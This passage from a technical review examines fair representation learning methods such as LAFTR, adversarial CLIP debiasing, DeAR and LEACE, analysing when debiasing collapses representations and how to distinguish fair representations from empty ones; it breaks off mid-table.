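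*Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (Wang, Koike-Akino and Erdogmus, 2018) tested this on handwritten digits. The digit was the protected attribute, so R was supposed to keep only the handwriting style. The model was a variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over R instead of a single vector.

Giving the decoder the digit was not enough to keep it out of R, though in theory it should have been, since repeating the digit there gains nothing. Without an adversary, a classifier could identify the digit from R 97.1% of the time in the ordinary autoencoder, 84.1% when the decoder received the digit, and 75.1% when both encoder and decoder did, compared with 10% by chance.

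Adding an adversary brought detection close to chance. The adversary had little effect on how well the autoencoder modelled the images when the decoder received the digit, but without the digit, quality dropped rapidly and the generated digits were badly degraded. The detection figures come from a network trained alongside the autoencoder, so a newly trained classifier might have done better.

Wang and colleagues also tried a method without an adversary, which pulled every input's distribution over R more strongly towards one fixed distribution. This also hid the digit, but it damaged the model more and made the images blurrier. At its limit, this method would cause collapse, because R would have the same distribution for every input.

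Giving the decoder S also allows it to reconstruct the input from an R that is uninformative by itself. In the earlier gender-and-skill example, an R that records only whether someone is "a skilled man or an unskilled woman" reveals neither gender nor skill by itself, but a decoder that also receives gender can use it to reconstruct the input perfectly. A target loss on skill would prevent this for skill but not for other labels.

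### Transfer to new tasks

*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) presents LAFTR, a method meant to let a data owner share representations without knowing what the recipients will predict. LAFTR uses Edwards and Storkey's three terms, gives the decoder the protected attribute, and replaces the adversary's cross-entropy with an average error that counts both groups equally.

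"Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations" (LAFTR) tested transfer on the medical records of more than 60,000 patients, with age (split at 70) as the protected attribute. It trained the encoder with reconstruction but no target prediction, which worked better in practice. It then froze the encoder and trained ordinary classifiers on R for ten new tasks, each predicting whether a patient had made an insurance claim for a particular condition.

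The unfairness score in the table is the gap between the age groups' false positive rates plus the gap between their false negative rates. The averages are calculated from the published figures for the ten tasks.

| Method | Average unfairness | Age group detected from R (guessing: about 74%) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained directly on each new task | 0.26 | – |
| Features from an ordinary network | 0.24 | 78.7% |
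| Features from a network with a fairness penalty | 0.23 | 78.4% |
| Adversary sees only the original task's output | 0.25 | 78.6–78.7% |
| LAFTR | 0.16 | 76.1% |

LAFTR was fairer than direct training on all ten tasks and the fairest of the five methods on seven. Madras and colleagues report an average improvement over direct training of about 20%, but their printed figures work out to about 41%. They describe LAFTR as losing only marginally more accuracy than the other transfer methods. Accuracy is a weak test of collapse here, because the rarest condition affected about 9% of patients, so always predicting "no" for it would be right about 91% of the time.

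Madras and colleagues write that without reconstruction, the adversary "will stamp out any information not relevant to the label". This overstates what the objective encourages, since it neither rewards nor penalizes removing information unrelated to S. Such information could still disappear during training, because nothing would preserve it. The transfer results don't include LAFTR without reconstruction, so they can't show how much the reconstruction loss helped.

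A model trained to be fair under one definition may not be fair under another either. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) reports that when LAFTR was trained for parity, its parity gap was 0.029 but its error-rate gap was 0.244. When it was trained for equal error rates, its parity gap was 0.125 and its error-rate gap was 0.074.

### Reconstruction with a distance measure

*Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2019) also uses reconstruction, but replaces the usual adversary with a critic. The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' representations, which is the average distance one group's vectors would have to move to match the other group's distribution. The encoder minimizes a weighted sum of reconstruction error and this distance. The decoder does not receive the protected attribute.

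The table gives the mean squared error when reconstructing the original features. Gender is the protected attribute, and the last two datasets come from a Chinese lending company.

| Representation | Adult | German credit | Fraud | Investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Autoencoder without gender as an input | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Feng and colleagues' method | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
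| Older method that assigns people to prototypes | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.86 | 1.10 |

Feng and colleagues normalized the inputs before training. If that means they scaled each feature to a variance of 1, a constant R would score about 1.0, because the decoder could do no better than output the average of each feature. Their method scored much better than that, while the older method scored close to 1.0 or worse.

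However, low reconstruction error does not show that R has lost information about gender. If the encoder divides every number in R by 100 and the decoder multiplies it back, the reconstruction is unchanged but the Wasserstein distance is 100 times smaller. R has shrunk almost to a point but still contains all its information, including gender. The critic was also linear, so it could compare only the average vectors of the two groups. Feng and colleagues correctly argue that no classifier can beat guessing when the true distance is zero, but this critic's estimate can be zero when the groups have the same average and very different distributions.

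When Feng and colleagues hid race in the Adult data, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for predicting income fell from 0.64 to 0.42. Answering "yes" for everyone would score about 0.39. They conclude that hiding race lowers the score more than hiding gender, but they had also switched from a linear encoder to a three-layer one. The same three-layer autoencoder without a critic averaged only 0.53, so about half of the drop may come from the autoencoder.

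### CLIP with its contrastive loss

Berg and colleagues trained the two prompt tokens on the adversary's loss and CLIP's contrastive loss together. The plus sign in their printed objective, mentioned earlier, would be correct if the adversarial term were the negative of the cross-entropy, a convention that Knobbout notes in both Edwards and Storkey's work and LAFTR. With the ordinary cross-entropy, the tokens should minimize

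$$\lambda\,L_{\text{itc}} - L_{\text{adv}}$$

where $L_{\text{itc}}$ is the image-text contrastive loss and λ = 0.05. The image-text pairs came from the training part of Flickr30K, a set of captioned photographs. (One sentence in the paper says "FairFace30K", apparently by mistake.)

The comparison method, CLIP-clip, comes from *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?* (2021). It deletes the dimensions of CLIP's embeddings that carry the most information about gender and requires no retraining.

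| Model | MaxSkew@1000 | NDKL | Flickr top-five recall | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.233 | 0.104 | 85.9% | 68.1% |
| Tokens, adversary only | 0.073 | 0.021 | 64.2% | 54.9% |
| Tokens, contrastive loss only | 0.247 | 0.104 | 90.6% | 68.4% |
| Tokens, both losses | 0.113 | 0.036 | 88.5% | 67.6% |
| CLIP-clip, 490 of 512 dimensions kept | 0.122 | 0.038 | 82.6% | 67.4% |
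| CLIP-clip, 400 kept | 0.073 | 0.023 | 78.5% | 64.6% |
| CLIP-clip, 256 kept | 0.056 | 0.023 | 63.7% | 55.8% |

Training with the adversary alone cut MaxSkew by 69% and Flickr recall by 25%. Training with the adversary and the contrastive loss together cut MaxSkew by 52% and raised recall by 3%. If the target is an even gender split, these MaxSkew values mean that the larger gender makes up about 54% of the top 1,000 with the adversary alone and about 56% with both losses.

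### Is the damage "wholly mitigable"?

Berg and colleagues conclude that joint training makes the loss of feature quality "wholly mitigable". The Flickr score is weak evidence for this, because the contrastive training used photographs and captions from the same collection as the test. The contrastive loss alone raised recall by 4.7 points, and adding the adversary lowered it by 2.1 points from that level, so the adversary still did some harm.

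ImageNet is a fairer test because its images were not part of this training. Training with the adversary alone lowered ImageNet accuracy by 13.2 points, and joint training recovered almost all of that loss (12.7 points). Some of the recovery probably came from repairing damage caused by inserting untrained tokens rather than by the adversary.

CLIP-clip came close to joint training. With 490 dimensions kept, it had about the same bias and was only 0.2 points less accurate on ImageNet. Its recall on Flickr was 5.9 points lower, but it was not trained on Flickr30K. Without the contrastive loss, adversarial training did clearly worse than CLIP-clip, which reached the same MaxSkew with 400 dimensions and was 9.7 points more accurate on ImageNet.

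Berg and colleagues object that CLIP-clip inevitably loses other information along with gender, because no dimension encodes only gender. The objection is reasonable, but their own method leaves the gender information in the image embeddings.

### Why λ gives no guarantee

Berg and colleagues varied λ and plotted bias against ImageNet accuracy. At λ = 0.05, joint training was more accurate than every version of CLIP-clip they tested. At 0.0001 or below, it did no better than CLIP-clip, and accuracy fell to about 55%, almost the same as with no contrastive loss.

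A rough calculation shows why such a small weight has so little effect. If a batch contains 256 image-text pairs and all the scores are equal, the contrastive loss is ln 256, or 5.55. Suppose CLIP starts with perfect matching and an adversary that gives the true gender a probability of 0.9:

| State of the model | Objective at λ = 0.0001 | Objective at λ = 0.05 | Objective at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
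| Original | −0.105 | −0.105 | −0.105 |
| All scores equal | −0.693 | −0.416 | 0.416 |
| Only gender removed | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |

Lower scores are better. At λ = 0.0001, total collapse scores only about 0.0006 worse than removing gender alone. At λ = 0.05 the difference is clear, but a collapsed model still scores better than the original CLIP, so training could move towards collapse if it does not find a way to remove only gender. Above about λ = 0.106, collapse scores worse than leaving CLIP unchanged. This threshold assumes the adversary does no worse than guessing. Label flipping can raise the adversary's loss without limit, so no fixed λ outweighs every possible gain from fooling a half-trained adversary.

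A larger λ also rewards the model more for keeping gender information when it helps to match captions. The contrastive loss alone raised MaxSkew by 6%, and the joint run reduced it only three-quarters as much as the adversary alone did. The best weight depends on the data and on how much bias is acceptable, so developers usually have to find it by testing. *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (2025), which combines target prediction with a Wasserstein critic, chooses its settings on separate validation data to balance accuracy and fairness.

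The retention loss also protects performance only on the kind of data it is computed on. In Berg and colleagues' setup, it helps the model keep matching Flickr photographs with their captions, while the adversary acts on faces and queries such as "A photo of a smart person". The scores on those queries could become mostly uninformative without raising the contrastive loss much, and the Flickr and ImageNet tests might not detect the change.

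## Does anchoring to the original representation prevent collapse?

Anchoring penalizes total collapse, and with enough weight it gives a collapsed model a higher training loss than an unchanged one. But the original representation contains the protected attribute, so anchoring also penalizes removing it. The published results conflict. Seth and colleagues used an anchor in DeAR and kept most of CLIP's accuracy, while Berg and colleagues added one to their adversarial training and got no benefit.

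Let z be the original embedding of an input and z′ the new one. The usual penalty is their average squared distance times a weight:

$$\mu\,\mathbb{E}\|z'-z\|^2$$

The encoder minimizes this penalty minus α times the adversary's loss. (The derivations and numerical examples here are new, not published results, except where a paper is named.)

### What a constant costs

Suppose every input gets the same vector c. If m is the mean of the original embeddings and V is their total variance, then

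$$\mathbb{E}\|c-z\|^2 = V + \|c-m\|^2$$

The cheapest constant is therefore the mean embedding, and it costs μV. In return, the best adversary's loss rises from H(S|z) to H(S), so collapse gains at most αH(S). Leaving the model unchanged is better than collapse whenever

$$\mu > \frac{\alpha H(S)}{V}$$

With V = 0.5, α = 1 and a balanced binary attribute, the threshold is 0.693/0.5, or 1.39.

For vectors of length 1, such as CLIP's, V equals 1 minus the average cosine similarity of two randomly chosen inputs, so a variance of 0.5 means an average similarity of 0.5. Face photographs may be more alike. If their average similarity were 0.8, V would be 0.2 and the threshold would rise to 3.47.

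The anchor also separates collapse from selective removal, which the adversary's loss alone scores equally. Suppose that all the information about gender lies along one direction, which accounts for 0.02 of the total variance of 0.5, and that the best adversary's loss is 0.325 before training. With α = 1, the objective takes these values, where lower is better:

| New embedding | μ = 0.5 | μ = 5 | μ = 20 |
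|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.325 | −0.325 | −0.325 |
| Gender direction removed | −0.683 | −0.593 | −0.293 |
| Constant | −0.443 | 1.807 | 9.307 |

Removing only gender beats collapse at every positive μ. It also beats leaving the embedding unchanged until μ reaches 18.4, above which the anchor preserves gender along with everything else. Between 0.74 and 18.4, removal ranks first, no change second, and collapse last, which is the order a designer would want. This range is wide because gender accounts for little of the variance here. It would be much narrower if removing the attribute changed a large part of the embedding.

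If the new embeddings stay close enough to the originals, they must still vary. When the original embeddings have total variance V and the average squared distance from them is D, the new embeddings' total standard deviation is at least √V − √D. With V = 0.5 and D = 0.02, at least 64% of the variance remains. But anchoring can still allow partial collapse, because erasing a feature that accounts for 0.001 of the variance adds only 0.001μ to the anchoring penalty, however important that feature is for a later task.

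### How far an adversary can push an embedding

The threshold above assumes the best possible adversary. With a fixed adversary, the reward for label flipping has no upper limit, but the squared distance from the original representation eventually grows faster than that reward.

Take a logistic adversary that computes w·z′ + b and converts it into a probability. Let p be the probability it gives to a person's true gender. Its loss changes with z′ at a rate of (1 − p)‖w‖, and the penalty pulls back at a rate of 2μ‖z′ − z‖. If the encoder can move each embedding freely, these balance at the best position, so

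$$\|z'-z\| = \frac{\alpha(1-p)\|w\|}{2\mu} < \frac{\alpha\|w\|}{2\mu}$$

No embedding moves further than α‖w‖/(2μ). A linear correction layer must apply the same transformation to every input, and the root-mean-square distance it moves the embeddings has the same limit.

However, this limit doesn't make the encoder stop at erasure. Suppose the adversary initially gives someone's true gender a probability of 90%. As μ decreases, the probability at that person's best position falls gradually to 75%. At μ ≈ 0.114α‖w‖², it jumps to 25% and then keeps falling. No value of μ makes 50% the best choice, because the adversarial gradient grows as the adversary's prediction gets worse. With this fixed adversary, an anchor therefore either leaves some gender information in place or flips the adversary's prediction.

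The limit also depends on w staying fixed. If training shrinks the gender signal without removing it, an adversary that keeps learning can increase its weights to detect the smaller signal, and a larger ‖w‖ allows more movement.

### DeAR

DeAR freezes the image and text encoders and trains one linear layer on top of the image encoder. For CLIP's 512-number embeddings, this layer has about 262,000 weights. DeAR adds the layer's output to the original embedding as a correction.

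Seth and colleagues first trained the adversary for ten passes through 86,700 FairFace photographs. The adversary has a shared layer of 256 units, followed by separate branches for seven racial groups, four age groups and two genders. They then froze the adversary and trained the correction layer for up to 30 passes. The distance term and the penalty on the adversary's highest probability each had a weight of 1, while the adversary's cross-entropy, which the correction layer was trained to raise, had a weight of only 0.0001.

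Given these weights, the probability penalty probably did nearly all the debiasing. With α = 0.0001 and μ = 1, the cross-entropy alone could move an embedding by only about 0.00005‖w‖, where ‖w‖ now stands for the adversary's steepest slope. Seth and colleagues suggested lowering the weight on the adversary's loss for race in the FLAVA run where skew flipped to another racial group, but that weight was already 0.0001, so lowering it would change very little.

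It isn't clear whether the distance is squared. Seth and colleagues write it without a square and call it the mean ℓ2 loss, while Jung, Jang and Wang (2024), in *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks*, write the same objective with a square. The difference matters because an unsquared penalty grows at a constant rate as the embedding moves away from the original. With that penalty, the best choice against the fixed logistic adversary is to leave the embedding where it is if α‖w‖ is below μ, and to move it without limit if α‖w‖ is above μ.

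The table shows MaxSkew for the top 1,000 FairFace photographs, before and after DeAR. The positive and negative captions describe people in flattering or unflattering terms.

| Attribute | Positive, before | Positive, after | Negative, before | Negative, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Race | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Age | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.38 |

The improvement was smaller on PATA, a set of 4,934 photographs that Seth and colleagues collected of people in settings such as a laboratory or at a computer. Gender skew in the top 100 results fell from 0.13 to 0.10 on positive captions and from 0.25 to 0.23 on negative ones.

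After debiasing with DeAR, CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 58.08% to 55.84%, so the model didn't collapse. A larger version of CLIP lost more, falling from 71.22% to 66.43%. (The paper prints this drop as 2.24 points, but it is 4.79.) On CIFAR-100, the error rate for the class "man" rose from 45% to 71%. Seth and colleagues saw increases only for classes of people, which they take as proof that DeAR works as intended. Some of that error is unavoidable if the embedding no longer shows gender, but a user who needs to recognize men would still count it as damage.

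Seth and colleagues also tried correcting for the attributes in sequence, with a separate layer for each. Bias was about the same. (They print gender skews of 0.75 for the joint method and 0.87 for the sequence, but the measure can't go that high for two groups of nearly equal size, so the values are probably 0.075 and 0.087.) ImageNet accuracy, however, dropped to 44.43%, possibly because no term limited the total distance from the original representation. Three corrections of equal length in the same direction give nine times the squared distance of one.

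### Later tests of DeAR

Jung and colleagues, who propose a rival method, tested DeAR on other tasks. On FACET, a set of photographs labelled by occupation, it reduced the average accuracy gap between men and women from 11.6 to 10.4 percentage points, and CLIP's accuracy fell from 52.2% to 50.1%. In image search, skew fell from 0.172 to 0.139 with no loss of recall, though the spread between test subsets was larger than the improvement. They also report that a linear classifier could still predict gender from two of the embedding's numbers about as well as before.

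The worst result came from SDXL, a text-to-image model. Jung and colleagues asked it for pictures of people in 83 professions without specifying a gender. The share of pictures showing whichever gender was more common for the profession rose from 83% without DeAR to 99.9% with it. When the prompt did specify a gender, the share showing the wrong one rose from 2.4% to 44.6%.

DeAR was designed for image encoders, so this is a harder test than its creators intended. Jung and colleagues also kept the original loss weights. The collapse threshold depends on V, so weights that suit one model's embeddings may be far too weak for another's.

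### The anchor that didn't help

Berg and colleagues took their ℓ2 penalty from a method for language models. That method, from Kaneko and Bollegala's *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings* (2021), fine-tunes models such as BERT to make the vectors for words like "nurse" or "doctor" perpendicular to those for gendered words like "she" or "man". It uses no adversary, but its debiasing loss also has a trivial solution, since the zero vector is perpendicular to every vector.

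Their anchor is the squared distance between each word's old and new vectors, summed over all layers. They applied it to sentences containing gendered words, and the debiasing loss to separate sentences containing stereotyped words. This reduces the conflict between the two losses, because the model can keep gender in "she" while removing it from "nurse". They gave the anchor a weight of 0.8 and the debiasing loss 0.2.

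The next table gives average scores on five language tasks. The last column is a control, for which Kaneko and Bollegala chose the words to debias at random from their lists.

| Model | Original | Debiased | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 75.8 | 74.9 | 75.9 |
| DistilBERT | 70.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 |
| ELECTRA | 72.0 | 73.6 | 72.6 |
| ALBERT | 79.2 | 67.5 | 66.7 |
| RoBERTa | 80.6 | 68.7 | 66.5 |

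Three models kept their performance, but ALBERT and RoBERTa lost about 12 points each despite the anchor. On one task with two possible answers, RoBERTa fell from 71.8% to 53.8%, not far above guessing. The control lowered performance as much, so the fine-tuning itself probably caused the drop, not the loss of gender information. Kaneko and Bollegala likewise suspect that these two models are more sensitive to fine-tuning.

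Berg and colleagues added an ℓ2 loss between the original and debiased embeddings during adversarial training, but found that fine-tuning "did not reduce bias nor increase feature quality". They don't report the loss weight, the scores or which layers they trained for this test.

| | Seth and colleagues | Kaneko and Bollegala | Berg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained part | One linear layer after the image encoder | The language model | Not stated for this test |
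| Debiasing signal | Fixed adversary that reads image embeddings | Dot products with gendered words | In their standard set-up, a learning adversary that reads ten similarity scores |
| Inputs the anchor covers | The same faces it debiases | Different sentences from those it debiases | Not stated |
| Anchor's weight | 1 | 0.8 | Not stated |

The anchor may have failed because its weight, μ, was either too high or too low. A very high weight would have kept CLIP close to its original state, with the same bias and quality. If the weight was very low, the anchor would have changed little about adversarial training, which made bias worse and lowered quality whenever Berg and colleagues trained CLIP's own layers. Both explanations fit their description, and testing several values of μ would distinguish them.

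Training the adversary alongside the model may also have caused the failure. Seth and colleagues tried this with DeAR's adversary and correction layer, as Berg and colleagues do, but the two never settled at a joint minimum, even with different settings. Bias rose above the original CLIP's level. For positive captions, gender skew went from 0.09 to 0.18 and race skew from 0.16 to 0.39. This is the closest to a direct test, but it used DeAR's correction layer and losses, so it doesn't show what went wrong in the other experiment.

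It may also matter which embeddings the anchor acted on. If Berg and colleagues trained only the prompt tokens, the image embeddings couldn't change, so the anchor could affect only the text embeddings. If they anchored only faces and the ten training queries, the penalty didn't directly apply to the ImageNet classes or Flickr captions. Nobody seems to have tested either explanation.

### Softer anchors

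Most uses don't require matching every coordinate of the original embedding, so the penalty can instead be based on changes in the model's outputs. Suppose CLIP converts an image's scores on K class descriptions into probabilities, and the penalty is μ times the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities. The penalty for a constant embedding is then at least μ times the mutual information between the image and the predicted class. With 1,000 equally common classes and confident predictions, this minimum is 6.91μ, so any μ above 0.10 rules out a gain from collapse when α = 1 and the attribute is binary.

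An anchor that measures the divergence between class probabilities doesn't penalize changes that leave all of those probabilities the same. The encoder can therefore delete gender without penalty wherever the classes don't depend on it, but it can also delete any other unused feature. For small changes, the two kinds of anchor differ less than they seem to. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing attributes from finished embeddings, points out that a squared distance with suitable weights on each direction approximates measures such as this divergence.

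A third option is to preserve the similarities between examples by penalizing the squared change in each pair's cosine similarity, with weight μ. If the average similarity is 0.5, mapping every example to the same vector raises every similarity to 1 and adds a penalty of at least 0.25μ, so a μ of 2.77 is enough to rule out a gain from collapse. Rotating all the image embeddings together adds no penalty, which is harmless when comparing images with each other but breaks CLIP's matching with text unless the text vectors rotate too.

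Softer anchors also conflict with debiasing. If the original CLIP gives men higher scores for "a smart person", matching its scores on that query preserves the bias. If it places men closer to other men than to women, matching its similarities preserves that grouping. A designer can reduce the conflict by choosing which outputs or pairs to match, much as Kaneko and Bollegala chose separate sentences for anchoring.

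### LEACE

The method in *LEACE*, short for least-squares concept erasure, avoids choosing μ. Instead of weighing distance against removal, it requires complete removal of linear information and then finds the smallest change that achieves it:

$$\min_r\ \mathbb{E}\|r(z)-z\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{Cov}(r(z),S)=0$$

where r is an affine function, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector. The paper proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when all groups have the same average embedding. The constraint is another way of stating this.

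The solution has three steps. LEACE first rescales the embeddings so that they have equal variance in every direction and no correlations. It then removes the direction that separates the group averages, and finally undoes the rescaling. For a binary attribute with average difference δ and covariance matrix Σ, this simplifies to

$$r(z) = z - \delta\,\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-m)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

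when Σ is invertible. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.8, and only the first has different averages for men and women. Deleting the first number changes the embedding by an average squared distance of 1. LEACE instead replaces it with the best linear prediction from the second number, which costs only 0.36.

For a binary attribute, LEACE removes at most one dimension, so it can't cause total collapse in an embedding that varies in two or more. In a test on short biographies, linear classifiers could not detect gender in BERT's embeddings after LEACE was applied. Accuracy at predicting professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between men and women in how often the classifier identified their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the profession classifier on the new embeddings raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened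 the gap to 0.158.

Making the smallest possible change to a representation doesn't always keep a model useful. Another experiment used LEACE to remove linear information about parts of speech from the input to every layer of several language models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing the same number of random directions from each layer left it at 0.69. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, worse than the 2.66 from guessing words by their frequency alone. The damage depended on what LEACE removed, and the distance between the original and edited representations doesn't measure that.

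### When the attribute is linked to the task

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains a problem with requiring equal group averages. In one test, the task is to detect a collapsed lung in 19,237 chest X-rays. The sensitive attribute is whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others.

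Suppose a score rises by d when a lung has collapsed, whether or not there is a tube. Patients with a tube then score 0.77d higher on average because more of them have a collapsed lung. LEACE forces the two averages to be equal. If it does this by shifting the scores of one group, a patient with a collapsed lung and a tube scores only 0.23d above a patient with neither, so the two are harder to tell apart. Among patients with the same diagnosis, those with a tube now score 0.77d lower, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can use the score to detect the tube.

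He and colleagues prove that this conflict is general for binary labels. If the task and the attribute are associated, no representation can keep a linear signal for the task while hiding the attribute from linear classifiers both overall and within each task label. This probably also explains why the gender gap returned in the biographies, since that gap compares men and women within the same profession.

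SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE that preserves the covariance with the task label, has the same limitation. He and colleagues' own variant, TC-LEACE, removes only the average differences between patients with and without the tube who have the same diagnosis. It leaves in any information that the diagnosis itself gives about the tube. On the X-rays, TC-LEACE recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE, and leakage within each diagnosis stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's.

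Neither version is guaranteed to stop non-linear classifiers from recovering the attribute. *LEACE* conjectures that preventing this without damaging the embedding is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data was generated.

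## How can one tell a fair representation from an empty one?

A constant representation passes the usual fairness tests, so a fairness score means little without a usefulness score and the score a constant would get on the same test. Telling a fair representation from an empty one requires training a new classifier on the frozen representation, testing the representation on unrelated tasks, and taking simple measurements of how much it varies.

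### What a constant scores

If R is constant, classifiers can only guess at gender and everyone gets the same decision, so the parity gap and the gaps in error rates are all zero. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn) includes random guessing as a similar baseline. It classifies the sentiment of tweets with 50% accuracy and has no gap between racial groups in true positive or true negative rates. Guessing therefore scores better on fairness than the paper's best method, which is 74.5% accurate but has gaps of 8.4 and 24.7 points.

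Rankings work the same way. Suppose CLIP gives every photograph in a very large collection the same score for "A photo of a smart person", and half the photographs show men. If the program breaks ties at random, the top 1,000 is a random sample. The number of men in it has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 15.8, and is off by 12.6 on average. The larger gender then has about 513 places, so MaxSkew, which compares each group's share of the top results with a target, is

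$$\ln\frac{0.513}{0.5} \approx 0.025$$

About 95% of random rankings have a gender skew below 0.06. The lowest skew Berg and colleagues reached by training CLIP was 0.073, so a model that ranks people at random would look fairer than any CLIP model they trained.

The baseline isn't always close to zero, though:

| Ranking with equal scores | Typical MaxSkew |
|---|---|
| Gender, top 1,000 | 0.025 |
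| Gender, top 100 | 0.075 |
| Gender, top 10 | 0.21 |
| Race in FairFace, top 1,000, equal targets for seven groups | about 0.29 |
| Gender, ties left in file order, files sorted by gender | 0.693 |

The fourth row uses the equal targets from *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023). White people make up about 19% of FairFace, which is more than the one-seventh target, so even a random order looks biased. The last row shows the same empty model getting the worst possible score.

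Near-perfect scores on two fairness tests at once can be a warning sign. Suppose a classifier has the same true positive rate t and false positive rate f in both groups, whose base rates are b_A and b_B. Its parity gap is then

$$|t-f|\,|b_A-b_B|$$

Suppose a classifier has the same true positive rate t and the same false positive rate f in both groups. If the groups' base rates differ, its parity gap is zero only when t = f, which means that its answers are unrelated to the true label. In the Adult data the base rates differ by about 0.20, so if the parity gap is 0.01, t and f differ by only 0.05 and the classifier is barely better than guessing.

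In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) report results for a debiased version of CLIP on one task, deciding whether a person's face is visible in a photograph from FACET. The model scored 99.8 out of 100 for both parity and equal error rates, but was right only 33.3% of the time. About 33% of the photographs have a visible face, so answering "yes" every time would do about as well.

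### Train a new classifier on the frozen representation

The adversary's accuracy during training is weak evidence about leakage, because the encoder keeps changing while the adversary learns. Elazar and Goldberg measured the difference between this accuracy and actual leakage in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained a network on about 160,000 tweets to predict either sentiment or whether a tweet mentions another user, and an adversary to detect the author's race (inferred from dialect), gender or age. The data were balanced, so guessing would be right half the time.

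In the run on sentiment and race, the adversary ended at 49.0%. A new classifier with the same architecture, trained and tested on the same tweets, reached 56.0%. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%.

| Task and protected attribute | New classifier, no adversary in training | New classifier, after adversarial training | Parity gap if its guess were a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
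| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 12.0 points |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 26.2 points |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 17.0 points |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 14.6 points |

The last column follows from the one before it, because on balanced data a classifier that predicts group membership with accuracy a has a parity gap of 2a − 1. Even 56% accuracy therefore allows a decision that treats the groups quite differently, with a gap of 0.12.

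New classifiers that Elazar and Goldberg tested on held-out parts of the training data still reached between 58.1% and 64.3% accuracy, so overfitting doesn't explain the leakage. They concluded that the adversary's score "cannot be trusted".

Making the adversary stronger sometimes destroyed the useful information. With an adversary weight of 5, sentiment accuracy fell to 50.0%, and with ten adversaries the main task could not be trained at all. The paper does not report leakage for the run with a weight of 5, but leakage near 50% would have looked like success.

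The result also depends on which layer the new classifier takes as input. In tests by Han and colleagues, the classifier could still identify race from the hidden layer far more often than from the output, so testing only the output would have missed most of the leakage. Their classifier was linear, so a stronger one might have found more.

*10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods on six datasets with a stronger attacker, a program that automatically searches for the best type of model and its settings. The program often predicted the protected attribute well above chance from the representations produced by the adversarial method and other deterministic ones, even when the decisions were fair. Methods that added randomness or rounded the representation coarsely hid the attribute better.

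Cerrato and colleagues also present a proof that a deterministic network with one-to-one activation functions cannot remove information. This is too strong as stated, because a layer with all-zero weights gives every input the same output. But with almost any other weights, different inputs in a finite dataset keep different representations, so a better classifier may separate inputs that a weak one cannot.

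### An adversary at chance can hide worse results

In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) added a small network to a face-recognition model. They trained the added network to keep recognizing people while making an adversary predict the same gender for everyone. They applied the adversarial penalty either to images of men or to images of women.

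| Images penalized | Men recognized | Women recognized | Gap | Adversary's accuracy on gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 89.5% | 4.6 points | 97.4% |
| Men | 87.7% | 85.9% | 1.8 points | 56.0% |
| Women | 92.2% | 83.8% | 8.4 points | 44.0% |

Penalizing images of either men or women made the model worse at recognizing both. Penalizing images of men narrowed the accuracy gap only because accuracy fell more for men than for women, while penalizing images of women nearly doubled the gap.

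Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that the new features are independent of gender, but the last column doesn't show this. An adversary that always answered "woman" would have been right 56% of the time, so an adversary that scores 44% is not the best possible one. A new classifier might still have detected gender.

### Test tasks that training did not use

Usefulness tests should include labels that no retention loss covered. If the target was skill, one such test is whether who speaks French can still be predicted from R. A CLIP model debiased on faces should be tested on animals, objects and captions from a collection it was not trained on.

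Each test needs its own baseline, the score that a constant representation would get. With unbalanced labels, a constant can get high accuracy, so AUC is often better. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half, so a constant always gets 50%.

In one of Tan and colleagues' datasets, of skin lesion photographs, 86% of the lesions are benign, so calling every lesion benign would be 86% accurate. CLIP without extra training had an AUC of only 52%, yet scored 99 out of 100 for parity. An ordinary trained classifier had an AUC of 88% and a parity score of about 82.

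### Measure variance and effective rank

The total variance of R is zero only if R is constant. The variance depends on the scale of the embeddings, so it should be compared with the original model's variance.

Effective rank estimates how many dimensions the embeddings really use. Let v_i be the variance along the i-th principal direction, meaning the i-th eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. Then

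$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{v_i}{\sum_j v_j}$$

For an embedding of four numbers:

| Variances | Total variance | Effective rank |
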